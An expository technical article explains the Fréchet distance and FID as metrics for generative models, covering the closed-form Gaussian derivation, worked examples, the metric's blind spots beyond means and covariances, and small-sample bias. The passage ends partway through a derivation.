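# The Fréchet distance as a metric for generative models: closed form, recall bias and choice of feature extractor

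## What it means to score a generative model without likelihoods

A generative model produces new samples meant to follow the distribution of its training data. A model trained on photographs of bedrooms, for example, outputs pictures of bedrooms that do not exist. Other models produce video, sound or protein structures. The Fréchet distance (FD) scores a generative model from its samples alone. A fixed function turns every real and generated sample into a vector of numbers, a normal distribution summarises each of the two sets of vectors, and the score is the distance between the two distributions. Lower scores are better, and the minimum is zero. The most common version, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), dates from 2017 and takes its vectors from Inception-v3, an image classifier. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) called it the method of choice for evaluating generated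 images.

The likelihood is the standard statistical score for a model of data. The FD is useful mainly where the likelihood is unavailable or misleading.

### Scoring by held-out likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to given data, or the probability density if the data are continuous. To score a model $q$ this way, a researcher keeps some real data out of training and averages $\log q(x)$ over the held-out items $x$. A higher average is better. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) describes this as common practice wherever the density can be evaluated, and as effective for most applications.

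Suppose a loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten. A model that treats the die as fair assigns probability 1/6 to every throw, so its negative log-likelihood is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits per throw. A model that has learned the true probabilities averages about 2.16 bits. These values are the average number of bits per throw that a lossless compressor built on each model would need. For images, researchers usually divide the total by the number of pixel values and report bits per dimension.

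Scoring by likelihood has a problem even when the density is available. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved that no procedure can reliably rank models by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which held-out likelihood estimates up to a constant, using a finite set of held-out data. Events too rare to appear in that set can determine the true divergence. The average of a bounded test, such as the share of generated programs that are correct, does not have this problem. The FD is closer to such tests because it compares averages of measured features, but it is not one of the metrics in the theorem.

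### Models with no usable density

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real data and so supplies the generator's training signal. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes how the generator samples. It draws a vector $z$ of random noise from a standard normal distribution and returns $x = T(z)$, where $T$ is a neural network. This procedure doesn't give the likelihood $q(x)$. Computing it for a photograph would require finding every noise vector that the network turns into that photograph and adding up their contributions, which is infeasible for a deep network. The noise also usually has fewer dimensions than the image, so most photographs correspond to no noise vector. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) calls models defined by such a sampler "implicit", and methods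 that work without the likelihood "likelihood-free". A likelihood-free metric is therefore a score that needs only samples from the model.

Diffusion models are a less clear-cut case. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), a fixed process adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image 1,000 times, until almost nothing of the image remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps. Computing the exact likelihood of an image would require integrating over all the noisy intermediate images, so training instead minimizes an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood or, in practice, a reweighted version of that bound.

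A plain diffusion model has a likelihood, but calculating it takes extra compute and involves approximation. A deterministic differential equation can turn noise into an image while tracking the log-density. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, note that this requires extra derivatives, which take roughly twice as much compute as the network's ordinary output, and they give an estimate that requires less. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, also improved the log-likelihoods of diffusion models to a competitive level.

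Guidance makes matters worse. It is the widely used practice of pushing samples harder towards a label or prompt $c$. At each step the sampler computes one update with the prompt, $v(x \mid c)$, and one without it, $v(x)$, and follows

$$\gamma\, v(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\, v(x)$$

with $\gamma$ above 1, which overshoots the prompted update. The result no longer fits the theory that gave the model its distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact guided density, but for a simplified setting: the prompted distribution is a mixture of Gaussians whose centres all lie equally far from a common point, and the unprompted one is a single Gaussian. Even there the general formula contains a differential equation that one still has to solve.

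Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* while choosing among diffusion models that propose engineered designs. They wanted the likelihood of held-out designs given the designs' measured performance, but it was intractable. The usual bound didn't help because the guided variants derive from a bound on the unconditional likelihood. The Fréchet distance was one of the substitutes they tried.

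### Good likelihood, bad samples

Suppose the likelihood is available after all. It may still be a poor guide to what the samples look like, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed with a short construction. Take an excellent model $p$ and a useless one $q$ that outputs white noise. Build a third model that uses $p$ one time in a hundred and $q$ otherwise. Its density is $0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$, and 99% of its samples are noise. Since the second term cannot be negative,

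$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log\left[0.01\,p(x)\right] \;=\; \log p(x) - \log 100 .$$

The ruined model therefore loses at most $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ nats per image (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits). This limit is the same for any image size, while $\log p(x)$ grows in proportion to the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, an image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the loss is at most about 0.002 bits per dimension. Differences between real models on that dataset can reach thousands of nats per image.

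The reverse also happens. A table of stored training images, drawn from at random, gives perfect-looking samples and a terrible likelihood on new data.

One could dismiss these as trick models, but trained ones show the same split. Ho and colleagues list both kinds of score for CIFAR-10:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood, bits per dimension (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
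| Gated PixelCNN, which generates pixel by pixel | 3.03 | 65.93 |
| Diffusion model trained on the true bound | at most 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Diffusion model trained on the reweighted bound | at most 3.75 | 3.17 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, if one takes the bounds at face value. Using the FID to judge sample quality here is somewhat circular, but Ho and colleagues found that most of their model's code length described image details too fine to perceive, which explains the opposite rankings without relying on a sample-based score.

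A related mistake is to compute the likelihood of the generated images and keep those with the highest. Theis gives the example of a coin that lands heads very slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw a long run of heads would suspect a fault. Similarly, when Karczewski and colleagues steered diffusion models towards their regions of highest density, they got blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that selecting by likelihood among 12,000 generated images strongly favoured simple pictures with clean backgrounds, whatever their quality.

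### From pixels to features

The Parzen window method estimates a density when only samples are available, but the resulting score is a poor measure of a model's quality. The method places a small bell curve around each generated sample, adds the curves up, and evaluates the density at held-out images. Theis and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with a crude model that only replays 10,000 averaged training images. That model scored 313 nats, where higher is better, while genuine training images scored 243 and a GAN scored 225.

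Part of the problem is that such methods measure the distance between two images pixel by pixel. Theis and colleagues cut a 28 × 28 window out of each CIFAR-10 image and then moved the window diagonally. The images looked almost the same, but a shift of two pixels was enough to give an image a different nearest neighbour in the training set. Small rotations and changes of lighting have a similar effect.

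The remedy is a feature extractor, a fixed function that turns a sample into a vector in a feature space. The function is usually a layer of a trained network. A network that has learned to recognise objects must respond similarly to a dog on the left of the frame and a dog on the right, so distances between its internal vectors depend less on exact position. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that distances in such spaces predict human judgements of similarity well.

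The size of this gain depends on the images. *JLD* (2026) compared image distances and found that on the PIPAL dataset, the pixel-based measure PSNR had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.255, while DISTS, a deep-feature distance fitted to human judgements, had one of 0.704. Averaged over four other datasets, the correlations were much closer, at 0.760 for PSNR and 0.900 for DISTS.

Those figures concern pairs of images. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) provide the closest evidence for whole sets in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*. They grouped real images into clusters and collapsed more and more of the clusters towards their centres. This destroys variety, so any sensible distance from the original data should grow. All the metrics they tested grew in a feature space, but two of them fell in pixel space, including a Wasserstein distance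 computed directly between the samples.

### Quality, coverage and the Inception score

Sample quality means how closely individual samples resemble real ones. Mode coverage means how much of the real data's variety the model can produce, where a mode is a distinct cluster or kind of sample in the data. Numerical measures of the two are usually called precision and recall, respectively. A model can have either property without the other. GANs are prone to producing good samples with poor coverage, and in the extreme case, called mode collapse, the generator produces the same output every time.

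Likelihood penalizes a model much more for missing part of the data than for producing bad samples. In the construction above, 99% noise lowered the log-likelihood by only 4.61 nats, but a model that assigns zero probability to a single held-out image scores minus infinity. Human judges tend to have the opposite bias, because someone who inspects samples one at a time can spot a malformed face but can't tell which faces the model never produces.

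The first widely used attempt to capture both in one automatic number was the Inception score, which Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed. It passes each generated image $x$ through an Inception classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and records the probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ that the classifier assigns to the possible labels $y$. A clear image should give a confident label. Over the whole set, the average label distribution $p(y)$ should be spread out. The score is

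$$\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far an image's label distribution departs from the average one. If every image gets the same label, the divergence is zero and the score is 1. If the images fall with full confidence into $k$ equally common classes, the score is $k$, so that with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the maximum is 1,000.

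Human judgments gave the Inception score some support. Annotators separated real from generated CIFAR-10 images with 78.7% accuracy, but with only 71.4% accuracy when Salimans and colleagues kept just the top 1% of samples by Inception score. Salimans and colleagues also warned against optimising the score directly. Barratt and Sharma illustrated the problem by slightly altering a GAN's outputs to reach a score of 900, compared with about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs, without making the images look more natural.

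Xu and colleagues point out that the Inception Score's formula doesn't use real data, which is a deeper defect. A generator that repeatedly produced one perfect picture per class would get the maximum score. On bedroom photographs, which fit ImageNet's labels badly, they saw the score improve as they replaced real images with generated ones.

### The recipe

The Fréchet distance still uses a trained network, but it also uses real data and compares features instead of labels. The calculation has four steps.

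1. Extract: pass a set of real samples, the reference set, and a set of generated samples through the same feature extractor, so that each sample becomes one vector.
2. Fit: compute the mean and the covariance of each set of vectors. The mean is the average vector; the covariance records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The normal distribution with that mean and covariance is the Gaussian fit.
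3. Compare: put the two means and the two covariances into the closed formula for the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians, which is zero only when both the means and the covariances agree.
4. Report: give the resulting number along with the extractor, the reference set and the number of samples, since a change to any of them can change the score.

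## The closed form for two Gaussians, derived and worked by hand

The third step of the recipe, comparing two Gaussians, uses a distance defined between any two probability distributions. To find this distance between two short lists of numbers, such as 1, 2, 6 and 2, 3, 4, we pair each number in the first list with one in the second, square the gaps and average them. The squared distance is the smallest average that any pairing gives. Pairing the lists in sorted order gives gaps of 1, 1 and 2, and an average of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Pairing them in opposite orders gives (9 + 1 + 16)/3 ≈ 8.67. No pairing gives a smaller average than the sorted one, so the squared distance between the lists is 2.

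For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, imagine drawing a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X$ follows $P$ and $Y$ follows $Q$. The two draws may depend on each other in any way at all, as long as each has the right distribution on its own. A rule for drawing such pairs is a coupling. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared gap that any coupling achieves:

$$W_2^2(P,Q) = \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2 .$$

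Optimal transport is the field that studies this minimum. If $P$ is a heap of material to be rearranged into the shape of $Q$, the minimum is the smallest average squared distance the grains can travel.

### Where the name comes from

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces two different quantities named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The older one, from his 1906 doctoral thesis, measures the distance between two curves. Textbooks explain it with a person on one path and a dog on the other, who can vary their speeds but never walk backwards. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish, so it depends on the largest gap between them along the way. It is still a standard tool in computational geometry.

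The FD comes from Fréchet's 1957 paper *On the Distance Between Two Probability Laws*. The paper develops a suggestion by Paul Lévy, which starts with a distance between two random numbers that occur together and defines the distance between their laws as the smallest value that any coupling allows. If the starting distance is the root mean square gap, the result is the 2-Wasserstein distance for single numbers.

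According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Wasserstein metric*, Corrado Gini introduced the sorted pairing of two lists before Fréchet did, in 1914, as an "index of dissimilarity". Leonid Kantorovich and others reached related distances through transport problems, and "Wasserstein" is a spelling of the name of another contributor, Vasershtein. So "Fréchet distance" and "squared 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussians" name the same formula, and the choice between them is mostly habit.

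### One dimension

Let $X$ have mean $m_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and let $Y$ have mean $m_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 ,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. The two distributions fix everything on the right except $r$, so the best coupling is the one with the highest correlation.

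For two normal distributions the correlation can reach its ceiling of 1. Set $Y = m_2 + (\sigma_2/\sigma_1)(X - m_1)$. A linear function of a normal variable is again normal, and this one has mean $m_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$, so it is a legitimate draw from the second distribution. With $r = 1$ the last three terms form a perfect square:

$$W_2^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 .$$

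Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real images, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on generated ones. The squared Fréchet distance is (3 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. If the two values were drawn independently, their expected squared difference would be 3² + 1² + 2² = 14.

Fréchet described the general case with a triangle whose sides $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ meet at an angle with cosine $r$, the correlation. The third side and $|m_1-m_2|$ are the legs of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the root mean square gap. As $r$ rises to 1, the angle closes and the third side shrinks to $|\sigma_1-\sigma_2|$.

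Fréchet also observed that the same formula holds for two uniform distributions, or any two distributions that differ only in location and scale. When the shapes differ, $r$ cannot reach 1, and the best coupling is again the sorted pairing, which matches each percentile of one distribution with the same percentile of the other. Salvemini conjectured this in 1954, and Bass and Dall'Aglio proved it over the next two years.

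### Any number of dimensions

Feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so they can't be sorted the way single numbers can. Dowson and Landau (1982) found the formula for this case in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982) solved the same problem independently in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, and learned of the other paper only when their own was in proof.

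Now $m_1$ and $m_2$ are vectors, and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ take the place of the variances. Write $x = X - m_1$ and $y = Y - m_2$ for the centred draws. Since $x$ and $y$ average to zero, the means separate from the rest:

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y] .$$

Here tr denotes the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a covariance matrix, this is the total variance over all coordinates. The mean term and the total variances are the same for every coupling, so the task is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y]$.

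An inequality from Olkin and Pukelsheim's paper settles how large that is. Let $S$ be any symmetric matrix that stretches space by positive factors along perpendicular axes. The squared length of $S^{1/2}x - S^{-1/2}y$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives $2\,x\cdot y \le x^{\top}Sx + y^{\top}S^{-1}y$. Averaging over draws,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y] \;\le\; \operatorname{tr}(S\Sigma_1) + \operatorname{tr}(S^{-1}\Sigma_2) ,$$

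with equality exactly when $y = Sx$. The bound is therefore tight if some $S$ turns draws with covariance $\Sigma_1$ into draws with covariance $\Sigma_2$, which means $S\Sigma_1S = \Sigma_2$. Write $C$ for the symmetric square root of $\Sigma_1$, so that $CC = \Sigma_1$. One matrix then does what is needed:

$$A = C^{-1}\sqrt{C\,\Sigma_2\,C}\;C^{-1} .$$

Multiplying out $A\Sigma_1A$ confirms it, because the inner factors cancel and leave $\Sigma_2$. With $S = A$, both traces on the right of the inequality equal the trace of the root in the middle of $A$. Substituting that maximum gives

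$$\mathrm{FD} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2 - 2\operatorname{tr}\sqrt{C\,\Sigma_2\,C} .$$

In one dimension $A$ is simply $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ and the covariance term is $(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, as before.

The derivation also produces the best coupling. Send each point $x$ of the first Gaussian to

$$T(x) = m_2 + A(x-m_1) .$$

This is the optimal transport map, and the FD is the average squared distance it moves a point. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses this interpretation to split the FD into contributions from movement along different directions in feature space.

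Two special cases make the covariance term easier to interpret. If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, both matrices are diagonal, and the term is the sum, over features, of the squared difference between the two standard deviations, as *Generalizing Point Embeddings using the Wasserstein Space of Elliptical Distributions* (2018) notes. If one Gaussian is a single point, the term is the total variance of the other. A generator in complete mode collapse, whose single output has features equal to the mean of the real features, would therefore have an FD equal to the total variance of the real features.

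Dowson and Landau used "distance" for the square root of this expression. People who evaluate generative models use the word for the expression itself, as does common software, including PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance*, which returns the squared value. Here, FD always means the squared quantity. Squaring doesn't change rankings, but it means that doubling every feature value quadruples the FD. It also means the FD can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For three Gaussians of equal spread with means at 0, 1 and 2, the FD is 1 between neighbors but 4 between the first and last.

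### A two-dimensional example

Let the real and generated features have the covariances

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix} .$$

Both covariance matrices have eigenvalues 4 and 1, which are the variances along the long and short axes of each cloud of points. The two clouds therefore have the same elongated shape, but the first lies along the horizontal axis and the second along the diagonal. Comparing only the eigenvalues would not reveal this difference.

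The root $C$ of $\Sigma_1$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, so

$$C\,\Sigma_2\,C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 3\\ 3 & 2.5\end{pmatrix} .$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to its trace, 12.5, and multiply to its determinant, 25 − 9 = 16, so they are about 11.05 and 1.45. Their square roots are 3.325 and 1.203, which sum to 4.528. Each covariance has a trace of 5, so the covariance term is 5 + 5 − 2 × 4.528 ≈ 0.945. If the mean of the generated features is also shifted by (1, 0), the mean term adds 1 and the FD is about 1.945.

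Correlation accounts for a good part of the 0.945. If we kept only the variance of each feature, we would compare standard deviations of 2 and 1 with 1.58 and 1.58, and get 0.51.

The transport map for this pair, leaving the shift aside, is

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.773 & 0.331\\ 0.331 & 1.436\end{pmatrix} .$$

A rotation by 45 degrees also turns the first cloud into the second, but it moves points farther than necessary on average. For example, it carries the point (2, 0), one standard deviation out along the long axis, to (1.41, 1.41), while $A$ moves it to (1.55, 0.66). $A$ gives the cloud the right shape by compressing it along one direction and stretching it along another, turning individual points less than the rotation does. Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, give the general reason that the rotation is not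 optimal: an optimal map must be the gradient of a convex function, and this rotation is not.

| Way of pairing the two centred clouds | Average squared gap |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 10 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 2.93 |
| Optimal map $A$ | 0.945 |

### The matrix root and the number of samples

A matrix can have many square roots. The formula needs the symmetric one with no negative eigenvalues. To find it, a program factors the matrix into its perpendicular eigenvectors and eigenvalues, replaces each eigenvalue with its square root, and multiplies the factors back together. The score needs only the trace of the root, which is the sum of those square roots, so the program can skip the last step.

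There is a further shortcut. Hamm and Korzeniowski show that the plain product $\Sigma_1\Sigma_2$ has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix inside the formula. In the example the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix} ,$$

which isn't symmetric but again has trace 12.5 and determinant 16. Dowson and Landau wrote their formula with this product, and the PyTorch function uses it too. Rounding errors can make an eigenvalue that should be zero slightly negative, with an imaginary square root, so code that follows this route usually has to discard small imaginary parts.

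Zero eigenvalues are common in practice because the covariance is estimated from a limited number of samples. Once their mean is subtracted, $n$ feature vectors sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the others and together they span at most $n-1$ dimensions. In every direction orthogonal to that span, the estimated variance is zero, whatever the true variance is. The matrix is therefore rank-deficient whenever $n$ is no larger than the number of features. The usual Inception layer has 2,048 features, so 512 images leave at least 1,537 directions with no measured variance, and a full-rank estimate needs at least 2,049 images.

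The FD remains finite in this situation because the formula takes roots of the covariances and never inverts them, but the expression for $A$ fails because it contains an inverse. A finite score can still be inaccurate, and a small sample biases the FD upwards. Apart from the problem of rank, a covariance matrix of that size has 2,098,176 distinct entries to estimate.

### Features that are not Gaussian

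The features of real images need not be normally distributed, and tests show that Inception features aren't. This looks like a serious objection to a score that begins by fitting Gaussians to them.

The derivation above contains most of the reply. The inequality used only means and covariances, so it applies to any two distributions that have them. Normality came in at the very end, to guarantee that $T(X)$ really follows the second distribution and that the bound is therefore attainable. Without normality the map may miss its target, but the bound stands. For any two distributions with these means and covariances,

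$$W_2^2(P,Q) \;\ge\; \mathrm{FD} .$$

The result is usually named after Gelbrich, whose 1990 paper placed the formula in the general theory of Wasserstein distances, although Hamm and Korzeniowski point out that it already follows from Dowson and Landau's theorem. The two lists at the start of this section both have mean 3, and their variances are 14/3 and 2/3. For them, the formula gives 1.81, slightly less than the true squared distance of 2.

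If the FD between two feature distributions is 20, the true squared distance is at least 20, whatever their shapes. Departures from normality can therefore make the FD too low but never too high, although sampling error can still inflate it. An FD of zero means only that the means and covariances agree. Fitting Gaussians is thus less an assumption about the data than a decision to compare only the first two moments.

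The FD can be zero for two different distributions because it uses only their means and covariances. Let $P$ be the standard normal distribution, and let $Q$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FD is zero. The best coupling pairs positive draws from $P$ with +1 and negative draws with −1, and its average squared gap is about 0.40.

How much the FD misses depends on how far the two distributions differ in shape. Gelbrich proved that it misses nothing when both belong to the same elliptically contoured family, meaning that their densities are constant on ellipsoids and follow the same profile outward from the centre. Two Gaussians qualify, as do two uniform distributions on solid ellipsoids. In *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026) worked out how much the FD misses when the contours are ellipsoids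 but the profiles differ. For example, they compared a Gaussian with a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. If the two have the same mean and covariance, the FD is zero and misses the entire squared distance. For one of the families of covariances they tried, that distance is roughly 20% of the total variance in two dimensions, 33% in 100 dimensions and 40% in a million.

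These idealised shapes show that the gap need not become negligible in high dimensions, but they don't show how large it is for image features.

### Sets that match in moments and not in content

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) shows that images that look like noise can get a better FID than real photographs. Chen started with 512 images of pure noise, each 64 pixels square, and adjusted their pixels by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The final images still look like noise, but their FID against the reference set was 24.7, while a separate set of 512 real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better). Repeating the experiment with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real photographs.

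Chen also worked with the features directly, using 2,500 samples so that the covariances had full rank. Artificial vectors in two clusters, rescaled to match the reference set's mean and covariance exactly, scored 0.003, while held-out real features from CIFAR-10 scored 19.5.

Much of the artificial sets' advantage over real data came from the small samples and from using the same reference set for both fitting and scoring. The held-out photographs differ from the reference photographs by chance, and with so few images that difference is large. The artificial sets copied the reference set's own mean and covariance, including its chance deviations. Chen ran a fairer version, in which the two-cluster vectors matched the moments of the real features in general rather than those of one particular sample, and the advantage disappeared. With 2,000 samples the artificial features scored 24.5 and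 the real ones 24.3, and with 25,000 the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. The metric still failed to separate the artificial features from the real ones, even with larger samples.

No choice of features would close the gap completely. Chen's proposition states that for every distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. The proof is short. If the original isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, we can replace its component along each principal axis of the covariance with an independent variable that takes two equally likely values and has the same mean and variance.

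Whether this matters for ordinary evaluation depends on the kinds of error generators make. In another experiment, Chen took real CIFAR-10 features, reduced to 128 dimensions, and altered them in eight ways, each in a mild and a severe form. Chen then checked how often the severe form got the worse FID, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

| Alteration of the real features | Severe form scored worse by FID |
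|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 98% |
| Added linear dependence between features | 100% |
| Samples pushed away from the real data | 100% |
| Shrinkage towards the mean | 27% |
| Nonlinear dependence, moments restored | 45% |
| Skewness, moments restored | 50% |
| Heavier or lighter tails, moments restored | 52% |
| Two clusters, moments restored | 55% |

The last four rows match the formula's prediction, because Chen reset the mean and covariance after each of those alterations. The first three rows are reassuring. The result for shrinkage is more surprising, since shrinkage does change the covariance. Each set had only 200 samples, and shrinkage also reduces the random error that a set adds to the score. This reduction probably outweighed the real loss of variety. With 2,500 samples and all 2,048 features, 10% shrinkage still improved the FID slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43.

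When Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, however, a significance test based on the FID detected the loss in 93% of trials, more often than any of the seven other methods tested. Dropping a class changes the mean and the covariance, which the FID measures.

A very low FID from an ordinary generator is still informative, because such a model has no particular reason to match Inception's moments while getting everything else wrong. It may not be informative for a model tuned against the score. In either case, FID stays the same when the two sets are swapped, so it can't show whether the generated features are too concentrated or too spread out. Chen's proposal, ZID, compares similarities within and between the two sets and reports a size and, when the evidence supports one, a direction. It scored the optimised noise at 17.2 and the held-out photographs at 0.86, where lower is better.

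*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) drops the Gaussian fit. It projects features from the newer image networks CLIP and DINOv2 onto many random lines and averages the squared Wasserstein distances along them. Each distance requires only sorting two lists of numbers and pairing them in order.

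## The Fréchet Inception distance for images and how a score is measured

Most papers on image generation still report the Fréchet distance in the form that Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). They were mainly interested in training GANs. They gave the generator and the discriminator separate learning rates and proved that training then converges under certain assumptions. They needed a score to show that the rule helped in practice, and they introduced the FID because the existing Inception score ignored the real data.

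Heusel and colleagues' argument for the Fréchet Inception distance starts from the fact that two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Polynomials are the usual choice, and their averages are the moments of a distribution. Heusel and colleagues used polynomials of a network's features instead of the pixels, and kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". They fitted a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities.

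The features come from the last pooling layer of Inception-v3, just before the network computes label scores. This layer averages each of 2,048 channels over the whole image, which discards most of the information about where things are. Heusel and colleagues computed the mean and covariance of these averages over all the training images and over 50,000 generated ones.

### The 2017 experiments

The new score was tested by damaging real photographs and checking whether the distance grew. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The whole collection served as the reference set, and 50,000 randomly chosen pictures were damaged in one of six ways, each at three levels.

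| Disturbance | Levels |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise blended into the image | 25%, 50%, 75% noise |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation 1, 2, 4 |
| Five black rectangles at random places | 25%, 50%, 75% of the image size |
| Swirl, which twists part of the image into a spiral | strength 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white | 10%, 20%, 30% of pixels |
| Replacement of faces by ImageNet photographs | 25%, 50%, 75% of the set |

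The FID rose with every step of every disturbance. For comparison, Heusel and colleagues subtracted the Inception score from its maximum to get a distance that should also have risen. Instead, it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell, which means the damaged images scored better than the originals.

The contrast may be partly due to the set-up. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) repeated the six tests with a slightly different split of CelebA, disturbing 160,000 training images and comparing them with 20,000 test images. The FID again rose steadily, but the Inception score performed well on more of the disturbances than in the original experiment. Both studies also used heavy disturbances, and a metric that detects a photograph made of 75% noise may still fail to distinguish between two good generators.

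None of the six disturbances reduced the set's variety. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of missing variety in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a comparison of seven kinds of GAN. They split a dataset with ten labelled classes into two parts, used one as the real data, and drew "generated" samples from the other. They drew these samples from one class, then from two, and so on up to all ten, with 50 random draws for each number of classes. Every sample was a real image, so only the coverage of classes changed. The FID was very high when most classes were missing and fell as classes were added.

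Lucic and colleagues also replaced Inception with VGG, another network trained on ImageNet. On CelebA, the two versions ranked models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.9. They left open what would happen with a network trained for a different task. They also noted that a generator that stored the training images would score perfectly.

The main finding of Lucic and colleagues was that no kind of GAN was consistently best after a search over 100 settings per model. A weaker method with a large search budget could beat a better one with a small budget, so the lowest FID a paper reports depends partly on how many runs the researchers did. Lucic and colleagues recommended reporting the distribution of scores for a stated budget instead of the lowest score.

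### One method, three scores

FIDs are hard to compare even across these early papers. All three groups trained a WGAN-GP, a popular kind of GAN, on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, Heusel and colleagues reported an FID of 29.3, Bińkowski and colleagues 37.5, and Lucic and colleagues 55.8.

Much of the gap is probably real because the networks differed, but the measurements differed too. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with the training set, Bińkowski and colleagues compared 25,000 with the 10,000 test images, and Lucic and colleagues compared 10,000 with the same test images. It is impossible to tell from the three scores alone how much of the gap comes from the measurement.

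### Why small samples score too high

A perfect generator has a true FID of zero, but a finite set of its images will still differ from the reference set by chance, in both mean and covariance. Because the FID cannot be negative, these differences make the average estimate greater than zero.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for the means. If $m$ generated and $n$ real images have feature covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, sampling error adds

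$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1}{m} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2}{n}$$

to the expected squared distance between the means. Errors in the covariances add more. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should hardly differ, the FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images and still falling. Lucic and colleagues made what looks like the same comparison and reported 5.19.

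If the bias were the same for every generator, rankings would survive it. Bińkowski and colleagues showed that it isn't, using an example with a single feature. Let the real feature follow a standard normal distribution, and let the generator have the right mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $m$ generated samples and an unlimited reference set, the expected estimate is

$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{m}\right)\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\,d_m\,\sigma ,$$

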